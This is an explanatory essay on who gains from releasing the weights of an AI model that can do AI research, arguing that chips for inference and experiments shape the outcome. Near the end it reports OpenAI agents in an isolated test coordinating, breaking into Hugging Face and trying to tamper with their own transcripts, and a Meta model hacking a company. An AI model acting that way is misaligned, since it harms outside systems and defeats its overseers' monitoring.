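# Who gains when the weights of a model that can do AI research are released: the role of compute

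## What released weights supply and what AI research uses up

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Leading models can now write training code, run tests and read the results, which is a good part of the work of building AI models. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model gives others something close to the labor of a research staff. Using that labor takes chips, both to run the model and to run the experiments it proposes, and most people who can download the weights have very few.

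People therefore disagree about who gains. Some expect such a release mainly to speed up rival laboratories and states that already hold many chips. Others expect it to strengthen the many smaller groups that could never have hired researchers to do the same work. Few authors have addressed exactly this question. Most of the relevant work is about how much a single laboratory could speed up its own research with its own models, so applying the results to outsiders who download the weights takes some inference.

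### What comes with the download, and what stays behind

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well, and they hold much of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, draws the usual distinction between open weights and open source in *Open Language Models*. An open-weights release lets anyone download and run the trained weights, while an open-source release also includes the training data and code, so that others can rebuild the model or study how it was made. Some releases fall in between (NVIDIA publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models), while the best-known families, such as Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, are open weights only.

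The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights ten days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight release up to then, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models reach back into long texts. A recipient who downloads K3 can run it on owned or rented chips without asking Moonshot. The recipient can also fine-tune it, training it a little further on chosen examples to change what it does well, at a small fraction of the original cost. The recipient can inspect the model's structure too. Using the published configuration file, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* reports that 69 of K3's 93 layers carry a fixed-size running summary of the text so far, while the other 24 can look back over all of it. The paper gives no such counts for another flagship of similar size, previewed three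 days after K3, because its developer had not disclosed the layout.

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) also points out that people who host a model themselves can keep the same version for as long as they like, whereas a company that serves a model over the internet can change it without notice or block a user. The drawback is that the developer can no longer monitor what people do with a model they host themselves. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) describes how an export-control order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. Such an order could not remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

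Licences put some limits on all this, though fewer than one might guess. Moonshot AI demands a separate agreement before commercial use from any company that sells access to language models and, with its affiliates, takes in more than 20 million dollars in twelve months. Internal use is exempt. So a rival laboratory may set K3 to work on its own research and owe Moonshot nothing, provided that neither the model nor its outputs reach outsiders. (Is a product that K3 helped to design an "output"? Hard to say, and Lambert notes that courts have yet to test much of this.)

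Released weights do not include an account of how the developer made the model. NVIDIA, which hosts K3, gives "Undisclosed" in its model description for both the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected and labelled it (NVIDIA, 2026). The weights also do not contain a record of what Moonshot tried and dropped, and a competitor might want that record more than the data.

### Models that can do AI research

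A research-capable model can do a substantial part of the job of an AI researcher or engineer, alone or under direction. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides that job into coming up with ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and gathering the data), running them, and analysing the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, interviewed researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and they said that implementation takes much longer than coming up with hypotheses. A model that only writes and debugs code therefore removes a large part of the labour.

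Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence on concrete tasks. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

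The ability to propose experiments is harder to test, and Anthropic's best evidence for it comes from a single project. Its agents had to find out how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The second limitation matters a good deal for a small group, which could probably afford $18,000 but would need enough chips to run production-scale models to find out whether a method still works at that scale.

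All of these figures are company-reported and come from closed models working on tasks with a clear score. K3 falls somewhat behind the best closed models on Moonshot's own benchmarks, so a recipient of its weights should expect less.

Models vary in how much AI research they can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks done at a frontier laboratory, some as specific as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. It rates each from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since applied the scale to its own AI research and development. The company put 26% of that work at level 4, where the model does most of a task and a person supervises, in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It put none at level 5.

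Full automation of AI research is a stronger claim than a substantial speedup. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, says that "some observers" think today's use of AI in the laboratories shows that full automation is on its way. The question of who gains from a release matters whether or not they are right. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, criticises an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* for missing the possibility that research speeds up substantially well before full automation. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines the two separately. A "3x AI" triples the pace of research labour, while an AI that makes human thinking obsolete must beat the top experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, at least twice as fast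 and at no more than five times their cost. Releasing the weights of a 3x AI would be enough to make the distribution of chips matter.

### Five inputs, and what the weights do for each

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI research turns inputs into better models. Research raises algorithmic efficiency, so a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. In the paper's example, the training compute needed to match GPT-2's basic text-prediction score has fallen by a factor of 700 since 2019, the year of that model. Finding such improvements takes cognitive labour from people and AI, as well as chip time for experiments and for running the AI. Efficiency, training compute and data then produce the next model. The paper covers the feedback loop as a whole and does not discuss releases, so the account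 here of what released weights do for each input is an inference from its scheme.

The clearest saving is in training compute. Moonshot has already paid for the run that produced K3, and a recipient pays only the cost of downloading the weights. Anyone who wants a model clearly stronger than K3 still has to pay for further training.

Cognitive labour arrives only when chips run the model. Cunningham and colleagues write the number of effective AI researchers as

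$$N = K C^{\gamma}$$

where $K$ is inference compute (chip time spent running the model), $C$ is the model's capability, and $\gamma$ says how far better models can stand in for more running copies. Released weights raise $C$. They do nothing for $K$, and with no chips $N$ is zero however good the model. Cunningham and colleagues take $\gamma$ to be about 0.15 to 0.3 when $C$ is the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools many benchmarks. On those values, a group that moves to a model five index points better gets between two and four and a half times as many effective researchers from the same chips. They call the estimate out of date, and it combines two studies with different tasks and different generations of models, so only the rough size deserves any trust.

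A release makes inference compute scarcer for the recipient, since a group that ran no AI research agents before (copies of the model doing research) now has a new use for its chips. This demand can grow fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. Compute also limited Moonshot as a seller. Krywko reports that it stopped taking new subscribers three days after K3's launch because it didn't have enough chips to meet demand. He quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who sees releasing the weights as a way to draw on computing capacity that other companies have built.

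Most of the dispute is about experiment compute, the chip time used for trial runs to learn what works. The laboratories use far more compute on these runs than on final training runs. Releasing weights supplies none of this compute. If an agent proposes training a small model with a new attention design, the run takes as many chips as it would if a doctoral student had proposed it. Anthropic says that doing the work now takes almost no human time but still takes compute. The weights may help indirectly, since an agent that writes faster training code or rejects bad ideas early gets more from each chip.

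Released weights supply little data, because the training set stays private. A recipient can have the model write new training examples, which Chan and colleagues describe as an increasingly important practice, but this also uses inference compute.

### Three recipients in their first month

The three recipients in this example are a university group with 64 chips, a start-up with 2,000, and a rival laboratory or a state with 200,000. The chip counts are invented, as is the even split between agents and experiments in the table below, but eight chips per copy of K3 is the set-up NVIDIA tested. One copy can serve several agents at once.

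| Recipient | Chips | Copies of K3 on half the chips | Chip-days left for experiments in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 64 | 4 | 960 |
| Start-up | 2,000 | 125 | 30,000 |
| Rival laboratory or state | 200,000 | 12,500 | 3,000,000 |

The university group spends its first week getting K3 to run. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release from access because published weights are useless without hardware and the skill to set it up. In the second week, the agents start reproducing papers and writing code faster than the students can read it. By the third week there is a queue, because four copies of K3 can propose more trial runs than 32 chips can carry out. The group would probably do better to keep one copy and use the other 56 chips for experiments. It could also do research like *Complex KDA* (2026), a study of Kimi Delta Attention, the design used in most of K3's layers,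 by an academic team with time on public supercomputers in Italy, Germany, Portugal and Spain. Such work probably needs the published design, and small models to test it on, more than it needs all 2.8 trillion weights.

The weights give the start-up a model that it could hardly have trained itself. It fine-tunes K3 on its own code and has a capable in-house coding agent within days. It must then divide its chips between running agents, running experiments and serving customers. If it plans to sell access to the fine-tuned model and its revenue passes 20 million dollars a year, it also has to negotiate with Moonshot.

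The rival laboratory already has its own models, so its staff first compare K3 with those. If their own model is better at research, they learn Moonshot's design from the weights and little more. If K3 is better, they can run it in the agent software they already use at scale. As an indication of that scale, Mint reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. The laboratory can test the agents' proposals on both small and large models in the same month. A state that downloads the weights also avoids sending any of its queries through a foreign company's servers.

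### Faster than before, or closer to the leader

All three recipients could be doing research faster after the month than before it, which would be an absolute gain. A relative gain means that the recipient is now closer to the leader, and a group can easily make an absolute gain without a relative one.

Suppose the leading laboratory triples its algorithmic efficiency every year, which is about the rate Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier estimates of progress in pretraining. Suppose also that the start-up used to improve its efficiency by a factor of 1.5 a year and improves it by a factor of 2 with the released model. Its research has sped up a good deal, but it still falls further behind by a factor of 1.5 each year, compared with a factor of 2 before. To narrow the gap, it would have to more than triple its efficiency each year.

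In the formula for effective researchers, the better model multiplies everyone's chips by the same factor. If the university group and the rival laboratory both move up from the same older model, the rival therefore still has 3,125 times as many effective researchers as the group, just as it did before the release. That ratio can change only if the two were using different models before, or to the extent that their research depends on experiments that only one of them can run.

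People who argue about open weights often have different gains in mind. Lambert wants open models partly for scientific understanding, which needs only an absolute gain, and partly to prevent the concentration of power, which needs a relative one. The worry about misuse is also mostly about absolute gains, since a small group that becomes able to build something dangerous is a danger even if the leading laboratory has moved further ahead.

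## The view that the gains go to those who already hold many chips

On this view, a release would mainly help the owners of large computing clusters. AI research advances through experiments on computers, and released weights don't come with the chips needed to run the experiments or the agents. Some companies and states hold far more chips than anyone else, so their research should speed up most. The points in this argument come from several authors, most of whom were writing about something else, and combining them is an inference.

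### From trial runs to unequal gains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the most support for the claim about trials. Epoch AI doubts that companies with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, mostly Chinese developers and makers of open models, can catch up through clever research. Laboratories need a lot of compute to find out whether a new algorithm still works at scale. Some ideas, such as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models), also save more compute as training runs grow, so they are worth more to a laboratory with more chips. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same companies could also pay for the best researchers, and Epoch AI concedes that the ideas may not have needed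 much compute to find.

A small model of the economics makes it easier to see what a release changes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance $p$ that a developer can reach as, in slightly simplified notation,

$$p = f_t(i)$$

where $i$ is the money the developer spends on training compute and $f_t$ describes how well money turns into performance at time $t$. As chips and algorithms improve, $f_t$ rises. A small developer can therefore train in a few years what only a large one can train now, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The large developer also gets more for its money (the performance effect), and has usually moved on by then.

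In the basic version of the model, people can use only what they train themselves. If someone publishes weights with performance $p_R$, a recipient has instead

$$\max\big(f_t(i),\ p_R\big)$$

Pilz and colleagues do not write this formula, though they do say that a release lets others get past the cost of training. By the formula, the release favours small recipients at first, since it lifts everyone below $p_R$ to that level and gives nothing to a laboratory already above it. But it does not change $i$. A recipient who wants to go beyond $p_R$ needs either a large training budget or a higher $f_t$, and research raises $f_t$. If the recipients with many chips make the discoveries and publish them, $f_t$ rises for everyone, and those with the largest budgets can still go furthest. If they keep the discoveries to themselves, as Pilz and colleagues say frontier developers increasingly do, only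 their own $f_t$ rises.

A recipient with more chips can run better agents from the same weights, as well as more of them, because reasoning models do better on hard problems when they get more computation per answer. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference compute counts as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, the compute used in the long first stage of training. By this rule, a recipient who can spend a hundred times as much computation on each problem gets answers like those of a model with about 25 times the pre-training compute. The gains are largest on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming, and Ord warns that many methods reach a plateau where extra computation stops helping.

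Ord concludes that open weights would do less good and less harm if users had to pay for the model's long reasoning themselves. But a developer could also use long reasoning during training and teach the model to give the improved answers directly. The released weights would then include the improvement, and recipients with few chips would lose much less.

Extra inference also helps recipients who have many chips but only a second-best model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) points out that smaller models can imitate larger ones if they run for longer, which shrinks the lead of closed models over open ones. A state with plenty of chips but access only to an open model could therefore make up part of the difference.

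Against this view, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that smaller actors can increasingly make real use of open weights. It gives the example of the Qwen3.5 family, whose developer publishes smaller models with compressed versions for local use. This is a good reply about open models in general, but it applies to AI research only when models of that size become good enough at research. K3 is far too large for consumer hardware.

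An anecdote gives some idea of how unevenly chips are distributed. In his newsletter post *Kimi K3* (2026), Lambert describes joking with Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand top-end chips to use. The idea shocked them, even though Moonshot is one of the better-equipped developers of open models.

At a minimum, the argument implies that a release leaves the gap between recipients unchanged, as Epoch AI holds for any trick that helps both sides equally. A bolder conclusion is that the gap widens. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to speed up their own research by running more of the best AIs than their competitors can. It describes the gains so far as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but thinks such gains could widen the capability gap within a few years even if the compute gap stays the same. Pilz and colleagues had suggested something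 similar in a footnote.

But Epoch AI is writing about companies that run their own models, and a release takes away part of their advantage. Since everyone gets the same AI, the laboratory that made the model could end up with a smaller lead than if it had kept the weights private. On this reasoning, the biggest winners are recipients who already had the chips but not as good a model, which could be a rival laboratory or a state.

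### Using a model without improving it

In 2016 the blogger Scott Alexander and several others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open. As he recalls in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), they did not yet know how much compute and training would matter, and they assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak. If they had been right, anyone with an open model could have been their own frontier laboratory. He finds that scarier than the present world, where people with a model's weights "can use it but not improve upon it".

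Alexander says this at the end of an essay mostly about crime and terrorism, and he does not discuss models that do AI research. Taken literally, the remark is too strong, since recipients can fine-tune a model to make it better at chosen tasks, but it is plausible as a claim about general ability. However, a model that can do AI research brings back part of the old fear, because the recipient also gets labour that can work on the model's successor for as long as someone pays for the chips. Most recipients could not afford to train that successor, so Alexander's reassurance applies well to hobbyists and universities. It applies much less well to a laboratory or state with 200,000 chips, which might well be able to.

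The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, reached a similar judgement about the industry as a whole. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of its report on open weights, says that open weights are unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, because of constraints such as access to compute. The NTIA expects more competition in the products that companies build on top of those models. It was considering models as products rather than as researchers, so its judgement supports the claim about chips but doesn't settle how much AI labour would change the outcome.

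### The same premise, opposite verdicts

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thought that unequal compute made open weights safer. According to TIME, he wrote in July 2024, when Meta published a new generation of its Llama models, that as long as everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute can "check bad actors with less compute". The side with more chips should then win, and he expected that to be the responsible side.

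Critics rejected both parts of Zuckerberg's argument. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent", and that the most authoritarian states would probably use models like Llama to hold on to power. Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, doubted that the side with more compute could always protect itself, since an attacker needs to get lucky only once. He gave the example of a virus that spreads in days while a treatment takes years. Pilz and colleagues take a position between his and Zuckerberg's. They think those with many chips could run more copies of a model, or faster ones, to find software flaws before attackers do. They expect this to work less well in biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage even against better models.

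If the model can do AI research, large institutions can also use it to build better models, which should widen their lead over weaker actors. That strengthens Zuckerberg's argument if the institutions are trustworthy, and makes Chaudhry's worry more serious if they are not.

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main fear is an authoritarian government that builds more powerful models than the US has and uses them for military superiority or repression. He called it "irrelevant" whether such a government's models have open weights, since the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. He proposes controlling chips, arguing that China makes too few of its own to build more powerful models than the US without American chips.

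Amodei was writing about models that a rival state's own companies build. If an American laboratory released a model instead, such a state would gain labour for its next model without paying to train the released one, and here the premise about chips counts against openness. Miotti complained of Zuckerberg, who had argued that China could steal closed models anyway, that "his solution is to just give it to them for free."

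Other writers on the rivalry between the US and China also treat chips as decisive. The Center for European Policy Analysis (2026), a think tank, holds that Chinese and American models are nearing parity, so compute will decide the contest, and wants Washington to press its advantage in chipmaking. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), disputes the parity and guesses that K3 is about six months behind the best closed models. He is just as firm about chips, and objects strongly to people who respond to each good Chinese model by proposing to sell China the compute to run it and build better ones. The Jamestown Foundation, which studies China, reports that Chinese officials support open weights partly because they offset a shortage of compute. China has fewer chips than the US but more than a university, so it could gain from a release whether the gains go to those who are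 short of chips or to those who have many.

Zuckerberg has since said something close to the view that releases mainly help the well-equipped. On an earnings call in July 2025, which Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes, he said that some models had become too big to be practical for many people to use, and he wondered whether sharing them was "really just primarily helping competitors". A year earlier he had argued that releasing any one model did not give away a massive advantage. His August 2026 essay, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) summarises it, emphasises the danger of concentrated control over superintelligence.

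### Those who sell and rent out the chips

If weights are free and chips are scarce, the winners may be the companies that sell or rent out chips. When people need two goods together and one becomes cheaper, demand for the other usually rises. A university without a large cluster has to rent one. The cloud company sets the price and decides who comes first when capacity runs short, which gives it some say over whose research happens.

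This view predates K3. The NTIA quotes a 2023 paper by Widder, West and Whittaker, who argued that compute is a significant barrier to reusing even the most open AI systems. The agency also notes that open models benefit the cloud market, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate. When Meta opened one of its models to commercial use in 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said that offering a choice of models would help keep Microsoft the "go-to cloud platform for AI work". The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups told the NTIA that the big cloud companies are not obliged to host open models and may favour their own.

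Mowshowitz makes the same point about chip sales. DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, sent technology shares down in early 2025. He considers part of that reaction a mistake, because anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy more chips, including Nvidia's. In July 2026 Nvidia, Intel, Amazon and Microsoft signed an open letter in support of open weights. Their signatures are only weak evidence for the theory, since OpenAI, which earns its money from closed models, also signed.

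Dean Ball's argument leads to a different forecast. He advised the White House on AI and now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). On 17 July 2026 he wrote that open-weight models "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on data centres and chips. As cloudmagazin (2026) explains his reasoning, if a free competitor soon matches every leading model, investors have little reason to pay billions for the next one. Ball thinks that open models get AI into people's hands about as fast as closed ones do, but that they slow progress at the frontier. If he is right, chip companies would lose orders from the largest laboratories while gaining them from everyone who runs open models. Chip companies would still come out ahead if the second kind of demand grew faster than the first shrank. (Ball works for a company with an interest in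 the answer, as do the chip companies that signed the letter.)

### From no AI researchers to ten

A group of five people that had no AI research agents before a release and can run ten afterwards gains a great deal, and may finish in a month what used to take a year. The NTIA also expects open weights to let academics and non-profits that cannot train large models contribute more to AI research, but it says the net benefit may be limited because research also depends on compute and training data.

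People who think that the gains go to the compute-rich can accept all of this and still say that the group has not caught up with anyone. They compare the group with its competitors because they mostly care about contests. Epoch AI asks who can compete at the frontier, and Amodei asks which state will have the strongest models. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can take the profit, so a competitor who has improved a lot but is still slower may get nothing.

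This reply fits some cases badly because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, many tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which a leader had almost nothing left to gain and others could catch up. A small group that wants a model for such a task does not have to keep pace with the frontier.

The comparison also does not always favour the large laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the released model takes a rival laboratory from the equivalent of 10,000 researchers, people and agents together, to 12,000, and takes the small group from five to fifteen. The laboratory adds 2,000 researchers and the group only ten, but the group makes a relative gain on a count of researchers, because the laboratory goes from having 2,000 times as many as the group to having 800 times as many.

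Supporters of the relative reply also have to count chips. If the group owns 64 chips, it had about 13 for each of its five people and now has about four for each of its fifteen researchers, even before subtracting the chips that run the agents. A laboratory with 200,000 chips goes from 20 per researcher to about 17. If researchers with four chips each can still find out most of what they need to know, the small group is catching up. The view that the gains go to those who already hold many chips is correct only if those researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

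## The view that the gains spread to many smaller groups

On this view, researchers with four chips each can still learn a great deal, and university groups and start-ups far outnumber laboratories with 200,000 chips. A release gives all these smaller groups a capable model on the same day. They can use it to try ideas that large companies pass over, and publish the results for others to build on. Most people who argue this way welcome the prospect, but others find it alarming.

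### A training run that recipients do not have to pay for

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He complains that universities produced many of the ideas behind these models and now can hardly get access to them. Released weights spare every recipient the cost of training. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter signed by companies, argues near the top that start-ups, universities and public institutions "can build on advanced models without training one from scratch".

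A rival laboratory saves the same money, but it could probably have trained a similar model anyway, so the release changes less for it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for this. If the developer keeps the model closed, each actor $i$ sooner or later finds an adequate substitute, by training one, stealing one or waiting for someone else's release. Commey assumes that this happens at a constant rate of $\lambda_i$ per year, so the chance that the actor still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. If the model is worth $q_i$ to the actor, an immediate release adds

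$$\Delta C_i = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

to the capability that the actor can expect to have at that date.

Commey wrote the formula for attackers and defenders, mainly in computer security, but it can be applied to AI research. As an invented example, suppose a rival laboratory would take four months on average to find a substitute, while a university group whose work needs the weights themselves would take five years. For a date one year ahead, the release adds about 5% of what the model is worth to the laboratory and 82% of what it is worth to the group. The group therefore gains more unless the model is worth over sixteen times as much to the laboratory, which it may well be, since the laboratory has 3,125 times as many chips.

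### Research that needs few chips

Much useful research takes little computing. In *What comes next with open models*, from his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert recommends building small models that do one to three tasks extremely well. A company could train LoRA adapters (small add-on sets of weights) for one small open model, with one adapter for each task. A large closed agent would then hand over any job that it does tens or hundreds of times. Lambert thinks that the small models could be ten times faster and a hundred times cheaper, and that hardly anyone is building them. One exception is Moondream, a friend's start-up that makes small models for images and text on a tiny budget. According to Lambert, Moondream's models compete with Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on real-world tasks.

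Improving the software around a model takes even fewer chips. Lambert describes an AI system as a mix of weights, tools such as search, and a harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and its user. A group can improve a harness without training anything. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, requires weights, but the network need not be large. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reports that engineers shrank the model from about 55 gigabytes to under 20, so that it runs on one consumer graphics card. Even research on more efficient training can begin with few chips. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that half of the 36 innovations he catalogued in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 would still have been possible under a cap of eight high-end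 Nvidia chips.

Groups doing this kind of work often lack people who can write the code and read the results, and AI research agents can do both. The agents would probably need a much stronger model than Muse Glimmer, though, so a group would still have to pay to run something like K3.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He also works for Google DeepMind, but says he writes only as a professor. He points out that open-source software needs little beyond the time engineers give to it, whereas training models also takes hardware and energy, and he asks where the funding will come from. AI research agents make this harder to answer because, unlike volunteers, they need chips to work.

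Other advocates of wide access make similar concessions. Konwinski wants a shared "research commons" with frontier-scale compute, funded by public investment and philanthropy, but expects that even this would not match the largest laboratories' budgets. The Microsoft-hosted letter includes a request that policymakers expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers.

### Many groups trying different things

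Zuckerberg makes the historical argument. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, dated 10 August 2026, he writes that major steps forward "rarely originate from established institutions alone". His examples are two brothers with a bicycle shop who believed people could fly, a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity, and a kid in a garage who thought everyone could have a computer. (The apprentice must be Michael Faraday, who made that discovery after eighteen years at the Royal Institution in London, where he had a laboratory. His example supports the case for equipment as well as the case for outsiders.)

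Konwinski thinks that a scarcity of compute can push researchers towards designs that the large laboratories overlook. Epoch AI gives a possible reason. A company whose training runs are many times larger wastes many times more compute when a risky idea fails, so it may stick to proven methods. Laboratories with less compute have more reason to try ideas that are unlikely to work but would save a lot of compute if they did.

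Suppose 200 groups each try a different idea, and each idea has a 1% chance of working. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. But if all the groups download the same model and ask it for ideas, they will probably get many of the same ones. With only 50 different ideas among them, the chance falls to 39%. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list duplicated effort among the reasons why adding researchers brings diminishing returns. Artzi values having many different models partly because it guards against everyone thinking the same way. One very good release that everybody uses could reduce that variety.

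Most of Zuckerberg's essay is about people using AI rather than building it. Meta would give free versions to billions of people and sell extra computing through an auction, so the chips would stay with Meta. Open models are one part of the plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta intends to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

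He also writes that AI that improves itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, so a system running on a fraction of the world's compute could outweigh everyone else combined. The simplest safeguard he sees is for several laboratories to reach that point at about the same time. He wants Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud companies to build so much compute that most of it can serve people's own goals. Small groups would benefit mainly as customers.

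### Small groups that nobody monitors

If small groups can do serious AI research with downloaded weights, so can groups with dangerous aims. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their proprietary models closed because they think releasing them would be too dangerous, according to the L.A. Times' *Zuckerberg lays out Meta's new vision for AI* (2026). Most warnings of this kind are about people misusing a model as it is, but a recipient could also develop a research-capable model further. One group might remove the safeguards, have agents make the model better at something dangerous, and publish the result, and another group could then start from that version.

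Under Commey's formula, such groups gain a lot from a release for the same reason that the university does. Opportunistic attackers have almost no way to get a substitute for the model, so their $\lambda$ is close to zero and a release gives them nearly its full value.

Nobody can undo a release. The signatories of the July letter concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, credits open weights with breakthrough research and wide access, but warns that others can fine-tune a released model to get round its safeguards. Commey's baseline subtracts a one-time loss from the value of any open release because copied weights cannot be recalled.

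It would also be hard to find out who was doing the research. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists open weights, alongside small models, hidden models, augmented models and decentralised processes, as developments that make AI less visible to regulators and harder to control. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, worry that automated AI research could compress years of progress into months. They want companies to report how far they have automated their research, outside auditors to check them, and governments to oversee data centres that do it. Those measures can reach a company or a large data centre, but ten people running a model on their own chips would be easy to miss.

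Even large companies lose control of their agents. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take a cybersecurity test in isolation coordinated with each other, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. OpenAI and outside investigators could study what OpenAI's agents had done. If agents run by a small group did the same, perhaps no one would investigate.

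Zuckerberg replies that the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, because no other system could then check theirs. Chan, Winter and colleagues also allow that spreading capability could help preserve checks on power.

People who welcome the spread of gains to small groups and people who fear it both assume that small groups can do research that matters. If serious AI research takes tens of thousands of chips, small groups can do little good or harm with it, and anyone who can do it needs a data centre that governments could find. Those who fear the spread can assume less, however, because a group can do damage by improving a model at one dangerous skill, even if the best laboratories are far ahead of it. Those who hope for a balance of power need at least some small groups to keep up. Evidence that small groups make modest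 progress would therefore support the fear more than the hope for a balance of power.

### Weights without the data or the recipe

James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, told the institute that a model with released weights and private training data is not an open model but "open distribution". Outsiders can run the model, but they can't study how the training data shaped its assumptions or test new architectures at the scale where new behaviour appears. Landay says that nearly every major advance in architecture, including attention and the Transformer, came from published research that others could examine in detail. If he is right, weights alone do not enable people to build the next model.

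Nobody can rebuild K3 from its weights, but a recipient who wants something better than K3 can keep training it or use its answers to train a smaller model, which is called distillation. Epoch AI reports that on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% and a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen distilled from it scored 94.3%. Very small models lose more. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version only 28.9%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, though it mainly helps laboratories catch up rather than overtake.

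Outsiders can also work out a recipe for themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Within months of OpenAI releasing o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories had built reasoning models of their own, some with several times less training compute. AI research agents should make this faster, since reproducing published results is one of the things they do best.

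Weights may still be useful for building the next model despite Landay's objection, but the objection affects who gains from them. A rival laboratory has little need for Moonshot's training data and recipe because it has its own, while a university group has to reconstruct both with few chips for trial runs. Landay wants universities to build leading systems themselves, but his objection implies that releasing weights alone favours recipients who are already well equipped.

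### Who profits from what small groups publish

Epoch AI doubts that small groups would gain the most from any discoveries they made. Large laboratories follow the academic literature and can copy a small group's idea as easily as the small group can copy theirs. Researchers also move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from universities to companies with far more chips.

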